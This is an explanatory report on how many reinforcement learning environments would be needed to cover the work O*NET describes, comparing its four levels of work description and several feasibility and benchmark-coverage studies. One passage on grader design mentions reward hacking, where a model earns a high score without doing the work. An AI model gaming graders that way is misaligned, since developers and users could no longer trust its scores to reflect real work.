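# Counting Reinforcement Learning Environments with O*NET's Four Levels of Work Description

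## What is counted when training environments are counted

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting in which an AI model practises a piece of work and receives a score for the result. Some environments are working copies of office software, such as a spreadsheet or a sales database. Others contain a software project with a bug. AI companies build some environments and buy others from specialist suppliers. One supplier, Mechanize, says its long-term goal is to enable the automation of "all valuable work in the economy".

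To estimate how many environments that goal would require, one needs a list of the work done in an economy. The US Department of Labor publishes such a list in O*NET, a database that describes 923 occupations. O*NET describes work at four levels of detail, with 41 entries at the broadest and about 18,800 at the finest, so the choice of level alone can change the estimate by a factor of more than 400. The estimate also depends on what counts as one environment, and the people who build environments disagree about that.

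### How a model learns in an environment

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece at random according to a set of probabilities. Its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, determine those probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights according to how well the model's own attempts turn out. Someone has to supply a test that separates good attempts from bad ones, but not a worked solution for the model to copy.

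Suppose the prompt asks for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the model has a spreadsheet of raw sales. The model takes an action, such as opening a sheet or entering a formula, sees what has changed, and takes another, until it finishes or runs out of turns. A grader then scores the attempt. The training program resets the spreadsheet and gives the model the same prompt again. Because the model draws its words at random, the attempts differ, and some usually go better than others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) used eight attempts per prompt in its experiments on two small open models.

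The training program then compares the attempts with each other. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, set out the arithmetic of one popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each attempt *i* has a score rᵢ and gets an "advantage":

advantage of attempt *i* = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

Here μ is the group's average score, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58. The program changes the weights to make the words and actions in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable, with a limit on the size of each update. Then it moves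 on to other prompts.

If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Builders therefore care about difficulty. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute. Several of them wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A lab might also discard a prompt once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so prompts become less useful as models improve. A simulated spreadsheet can remain useful because its owner can keep writing harder prompts for it, which is one good reason to count spreadsheets and prompts separately.

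### Environment, training task and grader

Barber and Denain define an environment by the actions a model can take and the context that determines what those actions do. Similarly, this report uses *environment* to mean the simulated setting a model acts in during training, consisting of its tools, its data and the rules for how actions change things. A *training task* is one prompt with one grader, run inside an environment. A *grader* is the test, program or judging model that scores an attempt at the task.

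A simple environment might consist of a code repository (a software project's stored files and their history) set to one point in that history, an operating system, and tools for reading, editing and running the code. The prompt is an instruction to fix a bug. The grader runs the project's own tests and checks that the ones that used to fail now pass. According to Barber and Denain, such an environment commonly holds just one training task, because setting up a repository is relatively cheap. To add another bug, a builder sets up another repository, or the same one at a different point in its history.

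With a spreadsheet replica, by contrast, most of the work is in building a spreadsheet program that behaves realistically. Once it works, the program might support hundreds of training tasks, such as creating a pivot table or correcting a formula, each with a reference solution that the grader compares with the model's output.

A supplier with 300 coding training tasks may report 300 environments, while a supplier with 300 spreadsheet tasks reports one. A buyer can't tell from either number how much of a job the product covers.

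### Where builders draw the line

The people Barber and Denain interviewed did not agree on what "environment" means. Some use it for a single container (a sealed package of software and files that runs the same way on any machine) with one training task in it, and others for a collection of containers with many training tasks. Some environments don't use containers. Most mathematics problems need no environment because the model uses no tools, so a supplier could sell ten thousand of them and, under this usage, have zero environments.

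The textbook definition is older and neater, but it does not settle what to count. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the agent as the learner that chooses the actions, and the environment as everything outside it. They describe the environment's behaviour with one function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. The environment therefore includes both the reward and the dynamics, the rules for how actions change the state. After each attempt, the environment resets to a standard starting state or to one drawn from a fixed distribution. Barber and Denain sum up the traditional usage as dynamics, reward function and distribution of starting states, where a "task" is one particular starting state.

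Even if a strict reading of this makes each new grader a new environment, 300 spreadsheet training tasks can still count as one environment when a single grader works for all of them. A builder can store each task's prompt and reference solution as part of the state, hide the solution from the model, and write one program that compares the model's output with the stored solution. All 300 tasks then have the same dynamics and reward function, and differ only in their starting states.

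Recent papers differ on whether the reward is part of the environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a set of states, a set of actions and the transitions between states. It assigns the reward, the starting states and the length of an attempt to the "task". One maze can then be used for finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps, and in principle the number of such tasks is unlimited. Li and colleagues, in the survey that sets out GRPO, include the reward in the environment, as the textbook does.

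At the far end is *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that automatically generates environments for software agents that do things like read mail and call online services. *ClawEnvKit* defines an environment as a written description of what to do, a set of tools with a log of their use, and a scoring scheme. Each prompt therefore counts as a separate environment, and the collection built with the system has 1,040 of them. They all run on 15 simulated services, in 34 combinations, so the size of the same collection could also be given as 34 or 15.

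### Why anyone wants the number

One reason to count environments is the amount of money AI companies may spend on them. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. A company spending that much would presumably want to know what fraction of the world's work the environments cover.

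The other reason to count environments is the ambition to cover all the work people do. In announcing Mechanize, its founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) promised simulated environments that capture "the full scope of what people do at their jobs", including long projects without clear criteria for success and coordination with other people. They equated the potential market with the total pay of US workers, around $18 trillion a year, or about $60 trillion for the world. For now the company concentrates on software engineering. Judging how far that is from the full scope requires a denominator, and a count of environments is the obvious candidate.

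Newer spending figures exist, but they mostly measure something wider than environments:

- OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on human experts and environments together, rising to $8 billion by 2030, according to the news site ForkLog.
- Mercor, a large supplier of training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, as 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, reported. Mercor's main business is expert labour for training and evaluating models.
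- The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. That is a Forbes estimate from November 2026, which appears in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* along with a warning that no separate figure for environments is available.

One estimate covers only environments, and it is much lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending with outside suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and forecasts that labs' total spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If Anthropic's spending grew at that rate, it would still be less than $500 million. This is a venture capital firm's guess, which is weak evidence, and it leaves out whatever Anthropic builds in-house. Still, the $1 billion figure is a budget under discussion rather than money spent,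 and it does not measure how many environments anyone owns.

### When two pieces of work share an environment

Any count needs a rule for deciding when two pieces of work can use the same environment and when each needs its own. The rule for all the counts below has three parts. Two pieces of work share an environment if:

- they use the same tools and data;
- the same kind of grader can score them; and
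- they differ only in starting state and prompt.

Two tasks have the same "data" if their records are of the same kind and laid out in the same way, even if the individual records differ. A table of revenue by region and a table of staff by department start from different figures, but they use the same spreadsheet program and the same scoring method, comparison with a reference solution, so they share an environment. Two bugs in one repository also share an environment, even though a supplier might sell them as two environments. Two unrelated repositories usually need different libraries and different build and test commands, so they count separately.

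Similar grading is not enough to count two environments as one. Barber and Denain describe a replica of the Airbnb website, where a training task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city, and a replica of a Bloomberg terminal, where it might be to find five-year growth rates for a list of companies. In both cases the grader checks an answer against the correct one. But the two replicas have different data and interfaces, so someone who has built one still has to do most of the work of building the other.

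The rule takes graders into account, even though a grader belongs to the training task and not to the environment, because a simulated workplace without reliable scoring is of little use for reinforcement learning and because scoring takes much of the labour. Li and colleagues, explaining why they automated the process in ClawEnvKit, call verification the bottleneck in building environments by hand. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said much the same about "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing the work, and one founder said that guarding against it takes many rounds of revision. If the spreadsheet prompt asked for a persuasive commentary on the sales figures instead of a pivot table, the rule would count a second environment. The tools and data would stay the same, but the builder could no longer compare the output with one correct answer and would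 need a judging model with a written marking scheme.

Tasks that share an environment can differ in difficulty. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar system from the data supplier Turing. Agents succeeded roughly 90% of the time when the prompt identified each calendar by its exact code, and roughly 40% of the time when it described the same calendars in ordinary language. Only the prompt changed, so both versions count as one environment under the rule. The rule is based on what somebody has to build, not on whether practice at one piece of work improves a model at another, which has to be tested by experiment.

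The rule does not specify how large a set of tools may be, and no definition removes this choice entirely. An office worker's mail, calendar and spreadsheet could count as three environments or as one simulated office. In ClawEnvKit, the same choice determines whether the count is 15 services or 34 combinations of them.

The pieces of work to compare come from O*NET, which describes work at four levels. A *task statement* is a sentence describing one duty of one occupation, and release 31.0 of the database has 18,838 of them. A *detailed work activity* (DWA) groups similar task statements, often from several occupations, and release 30.3 had 2,087 of these. An *intermediate work activity* (IWA) groups related DWAs, and the same release had 332. A *generalized work activity* (GWA) is one of the 41 broadest headings, which apply to all kinds of occupations. O*NET groups duties by kind of activity,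 not by software, so two duties under one heading may or may not share an environment.

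## How O*NET divides work into four levels

The Department of Labor launched O*NET in 1998 as a public source of information about jobs, for uses such as career guidance, retraining and personnel management. Its staff and contractors wrote the four lists of work at different times and did not have simulated workplaces in mind.

| Level | Entries | Ratio to the next level up |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements | 18,838 | 9.0 |
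| Detailed work activities (DWAs) | 2,087 | 6.3 |
| Intermediate work activities (IWAs) | 332 | 8.1 |
| Generalized work activities (GWAs) | 41 | – |

The three ratios multiply to about 460.

Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, according to the documentation for O*NET's *Task Statements*. Farm labor contractors have "Recruit and hire agricultural workers", office supervisors have "Recruit, interview, and select employees", and both count towards the 18,838 statements. A statement can link to more than one DWA, and O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* file contains 24,087 links, or about 1.3 per statement. Each DWA belongs to only one IWA, according to O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*, and each IWA belongs to only one GWA, according to O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs*.

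The DWA and IWA counts come from the May 2026 release, one before the August release used for the statement count, but they probably still hold. O*NET's *DWA Reference* had 2,087 entries in release 27.0, and O*NET had the same number of DWAs in release 29.1, even though analysts had added or updated DWAs and their links for 65 occupations in release 28.0 and 42 in release 29.0 (*Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*). The O*NET notes for release 31.0 describe the latest changes in the same words, this time for 205 occupations, which suggests that analysts mostly linked existing DWAs to more statements. The number of links rose from 23,850 in release 30.3. The upper levels look just as stable, since *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study that matched conversations with the Bing Copilot chatbot to O*NET activities, counted 332 IWAs and 41 GWAs in release 29.0.

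### Where the lists came from

The GWAs were part of O*NET's original design. American Institutes for Research, a contractor, drew up a "content model", a plan of what the new database should record about every job, and described it as work in progress. Its GWAs grew out of earlier research in job analysis, the systematic study of what jobs involve. O*NET still uses the GWAs as the top headings of the hierarchy and in a survey where workers rate how important each activity is in their job.

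Task statements come from more mixed sources. O*NET started with data from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the government's previous reference work on jobs. Over O*NET's first ten years, the Department of Labor replaced that data with information from occupational analysts and people who hold the jobs, according to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010). To write or update statements, analysts research an occupation, review its existing statements, revise them and add new ones. They mainly use Internet sources because these are quicker and cheaper to use than a direct survey, according to the O*NET report on this procedure.

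Workers then rate the statements for relevance, importance and frequency. Each worker in the sample fills in one of three questionnaires, on knowledge, work activities or work context. Each questionnaire also has a section on tasks specific to the worker's occupation, according to the O*NET survey documents. Where O*NET does not survey workers, it relies on people it calls occupational experts. By August 2026, it had data from workers or experts for 912 of its 923 occupations, according to its *What's New?* page.

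Respondents can also write in duties missing from the list. *A Preliminary Analysis of Occupational Task Statements* (Van Iddekinge, Tsacoumis and Donsbach, 2002) recommended a standard way to analyse these write-ins and to identify which existing statements are critical to an occupation. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised version of the process. Some write-ins lead to new statements, while others only change the wording of existing ones. For example, one proposal in an August 2024 O*NET file would give facilities managers the new statement "Review and approve payroll for employees", adding one to the count of statements. Another would change their duty to "plan, administer, and control" budgets to "plan, create, and manage" them, leaving the count unchanged.

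The DWAs began around 2002, when Labor Department staff wanted descriptions of work that were more detailed than GWAs but less detailed than task statements. The descriptions were for online tools that helped people write résumés and job advertisements. According to O*NET's account, the project used a database of skill statements from the state of Oregon. O*NET's *Summary Report* (2003) describes the resulting DWAs as information on work that is common across occupations, with each activity coded to the occupations that involve it.

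The National Center for O*NET Development, which runs the database, later revised the list in its Work Activities Project. *O\*NET Work Activities Project Technical Report* (Hansen, Norton and colleagues, 2014) gives the project's main aims as updating the DWAs and making them more useful for career exploration and human resources work. Release 18.1 was the first to include the files that link task statements to DWAs, DWAs to IWAs, and IWAs to GWAs. An occupation's DWAs now come from its individual task statements.

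Those aims help explain how DWAs are worded. A DWA has to make sense to people in different occupations, so it typically consists of a verb and a general object, such as "Prepare operational reports" or "Interview employees, customers, or others to collect information". Most of the detail about tools is left out. For example, one task statement for human resources specialists mentions human resources management software, but the occupation's closest DWA is "Maintain data in information systems or databases".

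That complicates a count of environments that depends on shared tools and data. O*NET does list software for each occupation, but it doesn't connect the programs to particular duties. For example, the profile of human resources specialists on O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, has 68 products under "human resources software" alone, but it doesn't show which of them a specialist uses to screen applicants and which to administer benefits.

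### One recruiting duty at all four levels

The job of a human resources specialist, as O*NET defines it, is to recruit, screen, interview or place people within an organization. A 2024 copy of the occupation's profile has 26 task statements and 22 DWAs. One of the statements concerns job applications, and it leads up the hierarchy as follows:

- **Task statement:** "Review employment applications and job orders to match applicants with job requirements."
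- **DWA:** "Administer personnel recruitment or hiring activities."
- **IWA:** "Perform recruiting or hiring activities."
- **GWA:** "Staffing Organizational Units."

A job order is an employer's request to fill a vacancy. At the level of the statement, the work is fairly concrete. Someone has applications and a list of vacancies and has to decide which applicant fits which vacancy, and it is easy to imagine the software and files they would use.

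The DWA *Administer personnel recruitment or hiring activities* covers much more. Singulariki, an independent website that republishes O*NET 30.3 data, lists 15 statements from seven occupations under it, including five for human resources assistants and four for human resources specialists. Some are near duplicates. The assistants' statement "Process and review employment applications to evaluate qualifications or eligibility of applicants" describes nearly the same work as the specialists' statement about reviewing applications, but O*NET counts them separately because they belong to different occupations.

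Other statements under the same DWA have little to do with reading applications. Agents for artists and athletes hire trainers to coach their clients. Compliance officers "administer oral, written, road, or flight tests to license applicants", which is not hiring and can involve sitting in a car or an aircraft with the applicant. Presumably an analyst put that statement under a heading that sounds like office recruitment because it involves testing applicants.

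The number of occupations rises from seven to 57 at the IWA level. Singulariki's *Perform recruiting or hiring activities* lists eight common DWAs, including "Recruit personnel", "Conduct eligibility or selection interviews" and "Hire farming, fishing or forestry workers". Human resources specialists have five statements under this IWA, coaches and scouts have four, and chief executives, choreographers and construction managers have one each. The list has separate entries for university teachers of anthropology and of psychology, with two statements each, because O*NET treats teaching each subject as its own occupation.

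The GWA "Staffing Organizational Units" covers recruiting, interviewing, selecting, hiring and promoting employees, but some of a recruiter's work falls outside it. Human resources specialists also have the DWA "Coordinate personnel recruitment activities", which sounds almost the same as the DWA in the example. Singulariki's *Coordinate personnel recruitment activities* shows it under a different IWA, "Manage human resources activities", and a different GWA, "Guiding, Directing, and Motivating Subordinates". Treating recruitment coordination as management is defensible, but it means that two duties one person might carry out on the same afternoon, with the same applicant database, share neither an IWA nor a GWA.

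The levels also do not always differ in breadth. Singulariki's *Perform human resources activities* shows that a DWA with 18 statements from 16 occupations has the same name as the IWA above it, so a reader who saw only the name could not tell which level it came from.

The survey ratings describe the same job in yet another way. O*NET OnLine lists 30 GWAs for human resources specialists in order of importance. "Communicating with Supervisors, Peers, or Subordinates" is first, "Working with Computers" is second, and "Staffing Organizational Units" is 25th. Workers rate each GWA for their job as a whole, so activities that are part of everything they do score highly. The hierarchy classifies each duty by its purpose, so reviewing applications counts as staffing in this chain even though the specialist works with a computer the entire time.

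### What the counts reflect besides the variety of work

The total of 18,838 statements depends partly on the number of occupations, so it does not measure how many different things people do at work. The 923 occupations have about 20 statements each on average, and the number for each occupation is only loosely related to how complicated the job is. Among occupations related to the recruiting example, O*NET OnLine lists 8 statements for farm labor contractors, 14 for agents for artists and athletes, and 29 for supervisors of office staff. Agents negotiate contracts, plan careers, manage clients' money and advise them on tax, so their work is probably more than half as varied as an office supervisor's. It is more likely that whoever wrote the supervisors' list divided the work more finely. The length of any list is also limited in practice, because workers have to rate every statement in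 a questionnaire.

If the government split an occupation in two, the total would probably rise by about 20 even though nobody's work had changed. The government does revise the classification, which had 1,102 occupations when the National Research Council reviewed it in 2010. It now has 1,016 titles, and O*NET collects full data for 923 of them.

The number of statements also doesn't depend on how many people do the work, so a rare occupation can have as many statements as one that employs millions. *Working with AI* therefore had to combine O*NET with separate government employment data to estimate how often American workers perform each IWA.

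O*NET also keeps a duty in its database only if enough respondents say it is part of their job. The percentage who say so is the duty's relevance rating. Before release 29.0, the minimum rating was 10%. Release 29.0 raised it to 25% for 80 occupations whose ratings were due for an update anyway, and for 466 duty statements in another 228 occupations.

O*NET's *Task Statements* file had 19,281 entries in release 28.3, just before the change, and 18,796 by release 30.3, a fall of 485. If O*NET dropped all 466 of those statements, that accounts for nearly all of the net loss. Release 31.0 then brought a net gain of 42. These changes in the count don't show that the variety of American work changed.

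A fall of 485 is only 2.5% of the list, which is small compared with the ninefold reduction from statements to DWAs, so an estimate of the number of environments will not depend much on which recent release it uses. The cut-off may matter more, because it is based on the percentage of people within an occupation who perform a duty. A duty that 200,000 people perform in an occupation of a million has a relevance of 20% and drops off the list, while one that 300 people perform in an occupation of a thousand stays on. A company that wanted to automate as much work as possible would be more interested in the duty that 200,000 people perform.

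The remaining statements are either *core* or *supplemental*. A statement is core if at least 67% of respondents consider it relevant and those respondents give it an average importance of at least 3.0 on a five-point scale. All other rated statements are supplemental. The statement on reviewing applications has an importance of 4.2, and Peirce College's *Career Details*, a career guide that repeats O*NET's wording, lists it as a core task of the occupation. All 15 statements under the same DWA have an importance of at least 3.4, so any that are supplemental must have a relevance below 67%.

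An estimate could leave out supplemental statements to focus on each job's central duties. The documentation doesn't give a total for either type, but the file labels individual statements, so they can be counted. The label is optional in release 31.0, so the two counts may not add up to 18,838. Leaving out supplemental statements would also have the same drawback as the cut-off, because many people can still perform a duty that is uncommon within a large occupation.

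O*NET's 18,838 task statements are typical examples of work, not a complete inventory of duties. *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (2026) quotes O*NET's definition of them as "exemplars of the types of activities workers in an occupation may perform". The definition also calls them the smallest unit of activity with a meaningful outcome, but whether an outcome is "meaningful" depends on who needs the description. The paper divides construction statements into smaller steps because a robot cannot act on an instruction that would be clear to a roofer.

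*Where can AI be used?* (2026) starts from the same statements but arrives at a very different count. Many statements, such as "Hire employees and process hiring-related paperwork", contain more than one activity. The paper breaks these into "atomic" activities, each with a verb and an object, and arranges them in a hierarchy with a median depth of nine levels. The hierarchy has about 40,000 activities across all levels.

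*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) labels the tests that researchers use to measure AI systems by the kind of work they represent. Of the 18,796 statements in release 30.2, 12,611 belonged to occupations that require medium to extensive preparation. Further filtering left 8,372, which the researchers grouped into 18 work activities. They had first considered O*NET's own headings, but found DWAs and IWAs too detailed for consistent labelling and the GWAs a poor fit with their scheme. *Working with AI*, which needed categories for chatbot conversations, chose the 332 IWAs as the best balance between specific and general. Because their purposes differed, the two projects could reasonably disagree about whether 332 categories are too many.

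## One environment per task statement: about 18,800

The task statement is the closest of O*NET's four levels to something a builder could work from. It usually contains a verb and an object, and its occupation gives some idea of the standard a grader should apply. For example, credit analysts "analyze credit data and financial statements to determine the degree of risk" in lending money. A builder could supply a borrower's accounts and payment history, ask for a risk rating, and compare it with an experienced analyst's.

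Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) chose task statements for a similar reason in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, which surveyed workers about which parts of their jobs they would like AI to take over. The researchers wanted complex, multi-step work that people do in their jobs, and they considered descriptions such as "track goods or materials" and "translate information" too low-level and isolated.

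One environment per task statement would mean 18,838 environments for release 31.0. That number is right only if software can simulate the work in every statement and the statements that need several environments happen to balance those that can share one.

The recruiting example suggests that this would take a lot of luck. An environment for the human resources specialists' statement about matching applicants with job requirements needs a database of applicants and a list of vacancies. A prompt might be "List every applicant who meets the requirements for a warehouse supervisor," and the grader could compare the model's list with a reference list. The human resources assistants' statement about reviewing applications for eligibility needs the same kinds of records and grader, so the two statements share an environment under the matching rule.

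The office supervisors' statement, "Recruit, interview, and select employees", needs more than one environment. Selecting can use the applicant database. Interviewing needs a simulated applicant who answers questions, and a judging model with a marking scheme to score the conversation. Recruiting could mean writing and posting an advertisement, which needs a job board and a different marking scheme. The three statements therefore need three environments in total, but the matching numbers are a coincidence, because all three statements share the applicant database environment and only the supervisors' statement uses the other two.

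### Which statements software can simulate

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) assessed how feasible it would be to build a reinforcement learning environment for each of 17,951 task statements in 894 occupations. They took the statements from O*NET's ratings file for release 30.0, which is presumably why their list is shorter than the full one.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, scored the statements. For each one, it received the text, the occupation's title and a rubric that the researchers had developed with reinforcement learning experts. It first checked whether the work requires substantial physical interaction with the world and, if so, gave the statement a zero. Otherwise it identified the work's main output and the likely obstacle to training, then gave a justification and a score from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions. Its instructions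 were to assume that training starts from a capable general-purpose model, and to consider methods available now or plausible within five years.

The table gives the two ends of each scale and the mean score of the statements that passed the physical test.

| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge, and they disagree | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
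| Simulability | Needs live markets or real people with something at stake | Already digital and very cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | Key information is tacit or physical | All information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every instance is unique | All instances have the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions that depend on each other | One input and one output | 5.4 |
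| Feedback | Rare, late and hard to break down | Immediate, at every step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Complex proprietary screens, no scripting | Text, code or an interface for programs | 6.6 |
| Tangible output | Quality lies in a process or relationship | A self-contained product | 6.6 |

The RL Feasibility Index of a statement is its average score S̄ on the eight dimensions, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

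index = (S̄ − 1) / 9 × 100

A statement that scores 8 on four dimensions and 5 on the other four has an average of 6.5 and an index of about 61. For each occupation, the researchers averaged the indexes of its statements, giving more weight to those that O*NET rates more important. The weights hardly mattered, since the weighted and unweighted averages correlate at 0.9995.

The physical test is the most useful part of this for counting environments. Of the 17,893 statements with valid scores, 43.9% failed it, which leaves 10,045. If the same share of the 18,838 statements in release 31.0 passed, about 10,600 would remain. The researchers excluded physical work because they were interested in software-only environments. A company that trains robots in simulation would exclude different tasks.

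An environment for a statement that passed may still be hard to build. Mental health counselors, for example, rank slightly above the median occupation in statements that pass, even though a simulated client is a poor substitute for someone in distress. The statements that passed have a mean index of 52. They scored lowest on variability and verification, so the common obstacles are work that differs a lot between instances and results that are hard to check.

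The index also gives all eight dimensions equal weight, although Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe simulability as a prerequisite, without which training is impractical. A high index therefore doesn't prove that every necessary condition holds. A statement with 1 for simulability and 10 for everything else would have an index of 87.5, well above the average for any occupation. Such extreme cases are probably rare because most of the dimensions rise and fall together, with a single underlying factor accounting for 69% of the variation in scores.

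Data entry keyers have the highest average feasibility (76.1), followed by proofreaders (75.5) and payroll clerks (75.2). Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers and stonemasons. By broad group, the average is 56.1 for computer and mathematical occupations, 53.2 for office and administrative support and 7.6 for construction. Average feasibility rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of positions to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. Middle-ranking employees have higher averages than beginners or executives.

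The researchers compared these results with an older, much-cited index by Eloundou and colleagues, which measures whether a language model could halve the time a duty takes. The correlation between the two indexes across occupations is 0.912, but it drops to 0.379 when the comparison includes only statements that pass the physical test. Most of the agreement therefore comes from manual work, where both indexes are low. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high on training feasibility and low on the older index because their work involves little text but has clear outcomes and quick feedback. Musicians and chief executives show the opposite pattern.

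To check whether the choice of scoring model mattered, the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Scores from pairs of models correlated at 0.965 to 0.971 for occupations and 0.868 to 0.898 for individual statements. GLM-5.3 gave higher scores, with a mean of 59.6 for statements that passed, against about 52 for the other two. On the physical test, pairs of models agreed on 93.6% to 95.3% of statements, and the share of statements with a score of zero stayed between 42.8% and 43.9%. The estimate of 10,600 therefore does not depend much on which of these models does the scoring. All three used the same rubric, though, and could share the same mistakes, so someone who had tried to build a few hundred of these environments would be a better judge.

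The index rates feasibility and does not count environments. The scoring model received one statement per request, so its ratings don't reflect whether two statements could use the same simulation. The index also has no cut-off for feasibility, so there is no natural way to reduce the 10,600 further.

### Whether the occupation changes the work

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink told the scoring model to judge each statement in the context of its occupation. They argue the same words can describe very different work. For a statistical assistant, "prepare reports" means formatting tables of numbers, while for a chief sustainability officer it means combining qualitative evidence with the views of interested parties. A legal secretary's correspondence is mostly routine and follows templates, but a chief executive's can be strategic and have serious consequences.

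If they are right, O*NET has good reason to list similar duties separately for each occupation. Under the matching rule, the two kinds of report need separate environments. A grader can compare the assistant's tables with a correct version, whereas the sustainability report needs different source material and a judging model. It is less clear whether the letters need separate environments. Both writers use a word processor and a mailbox, and a judging model could score both letters. The chief executive's letter would perhaps need a stricter marking scheme, but a difference in difficulty does not require a new environment.

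The index can't show how often the occupation matters, because the model's prompt stated that identically worded tasks can differ greatly in feasibility. Any differences in the scores partly reflect that instruction.

Some independent evidence comes from how people use AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) compares similar steps in different workflows and finds that people are more likely to give a step to AI when AI also does the steps before or after it. The surrounding job therefore affects whether AI does a piece of work, even when the work is similar. But this is evidence about using AI, not training it. A company might give AI a step in one workflow but not in another, and still train the model for both in one simulation.

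Counting a new environment for every change of occupation also makes the total depend on which classification of occupations is used. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of the work people could delegate to AI agents, matched O*NET's statements to ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. One O*NET occupation can correspond to several international groups, so 18,796 statements became 30,549 statement-group pairs. If each pair needed its own environment, switching classifications would add almost 12,000 environments without any change in the work.

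### A much stricter filter

Shao and colleagues also wanted to limit O*NET's list to work that software agents could do, and they cut it much further, from 18,796 statements to 2,131. The remaining statements belong to 287 occupations. Each of them met four conditions:

- GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged that the occupation mainly involves using computers.
- GPT-4o judged that a worker could do the duty on a computer.
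- O*NET had labelled the statement core or supplemental.
- Workers do the duty more than once a month.

Only 11% of statements remained, compared with the 56% that passed Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's physical test. The 8,372 statements in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* fall in between.

Much of the difference probably comes from the condition about occupations, which removes every duty in a job that isn't mainly computer work. If GPT-4o classified nursing as not mainly computer work, all of a nurse's record-keeping would be removed, although a hospital records system is the sort of program that builders copy. The condition about frequency removes work like preparing an annual budget, which may take weeks and matter a great deal. Requiring a label removes statements because O*NET's data are incomplete, not because of the work they describe.

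None of this was a problem for a survey that needed familiar computer work to ask people about. For counting environments, the 2,131 tasks are more useful as a starting list than as a total. Frequent duties in computer-based jobs are attractive to a builder because, as Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out, an environment has a fixed cost that is recovered only if enough people do the work. Anyone who wants to cover all valuable work would still need environments for tasks like the nurse's records and the annual budget.

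### How many statements public benchmarks cover

Mercor, the training data supplier, has tried to measure how much of O*NET's list is already covered by AI benchmarks. Benchmarks are tests, not training environments, but a benchmark for agents has much the same parts as an environment: a prompt, tools, data and a grader. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* covers 29 benchmarks. A language model tagged each prompt with all the O*NET statements it seemed to match. For its own benchmarks, Mercor checked these tags against those of human experts.

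The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 statements, or 4.9%, counting a statement as covered if at least five prompts match it. Coverage of occupations looks much better, at 208 of 923, because an occupation counts if it has at least one covered statement. On average, a covered occupation has only four or five covered statements out of about 20. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computer and mathematical occupations, 12 of 89 in the main healthcare group and none in six of the 22 job families.

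Requiring five matching prompts greatly reduces the number of statements that count as covered. The map also has a setting that requires only one, which adds every statement with one to four matching prompts. For example, a benchmark might have 25 prompts, the minimum number of public tasks for most of the benchmarks on Mercor's list. If each prompt matched one statement, the benchmark could cover up to 25 statements at the lower setting but no more than five at the higher one. Both numbers can rise when a prompt matches several statements.

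Requiring five prompts per statement is more sensible than requiring one, because with one, a single wrong tag from the language model can make a statement look covered. One prompt is also weak evidence that a model can do a duty in general. Even five can be too few for a broad statement. Lawyers "prepare, draft, and review legal documents", and O*NET's examples range from wills to patent applications, but five prompts about leases would be enough to count the whole statement as covered.

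Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. The other 10% is about twice the share of task statements covered, so the covered tasks seem to take more time than average. Mercor also found that benchmarks are more likely to cover duties in occupations with a large total wage bill. For example, lawyers' work has a lot of coverage, but the work of legal secretaries and court clerks has very little. Some of the secretaries' duties could probably be tested in the same document systems as the lawyers', so some of the gaps may require new prompts rather than new environments.

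The figure of 924 is probably too low. Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models have already mastered, limited the number per job family, and considered mostly public ones. It acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower, and calls the results provisional. The environments that AI companies build or buy privately are also missing, so the map does not show how much of the work O*NET lists has been simulated.

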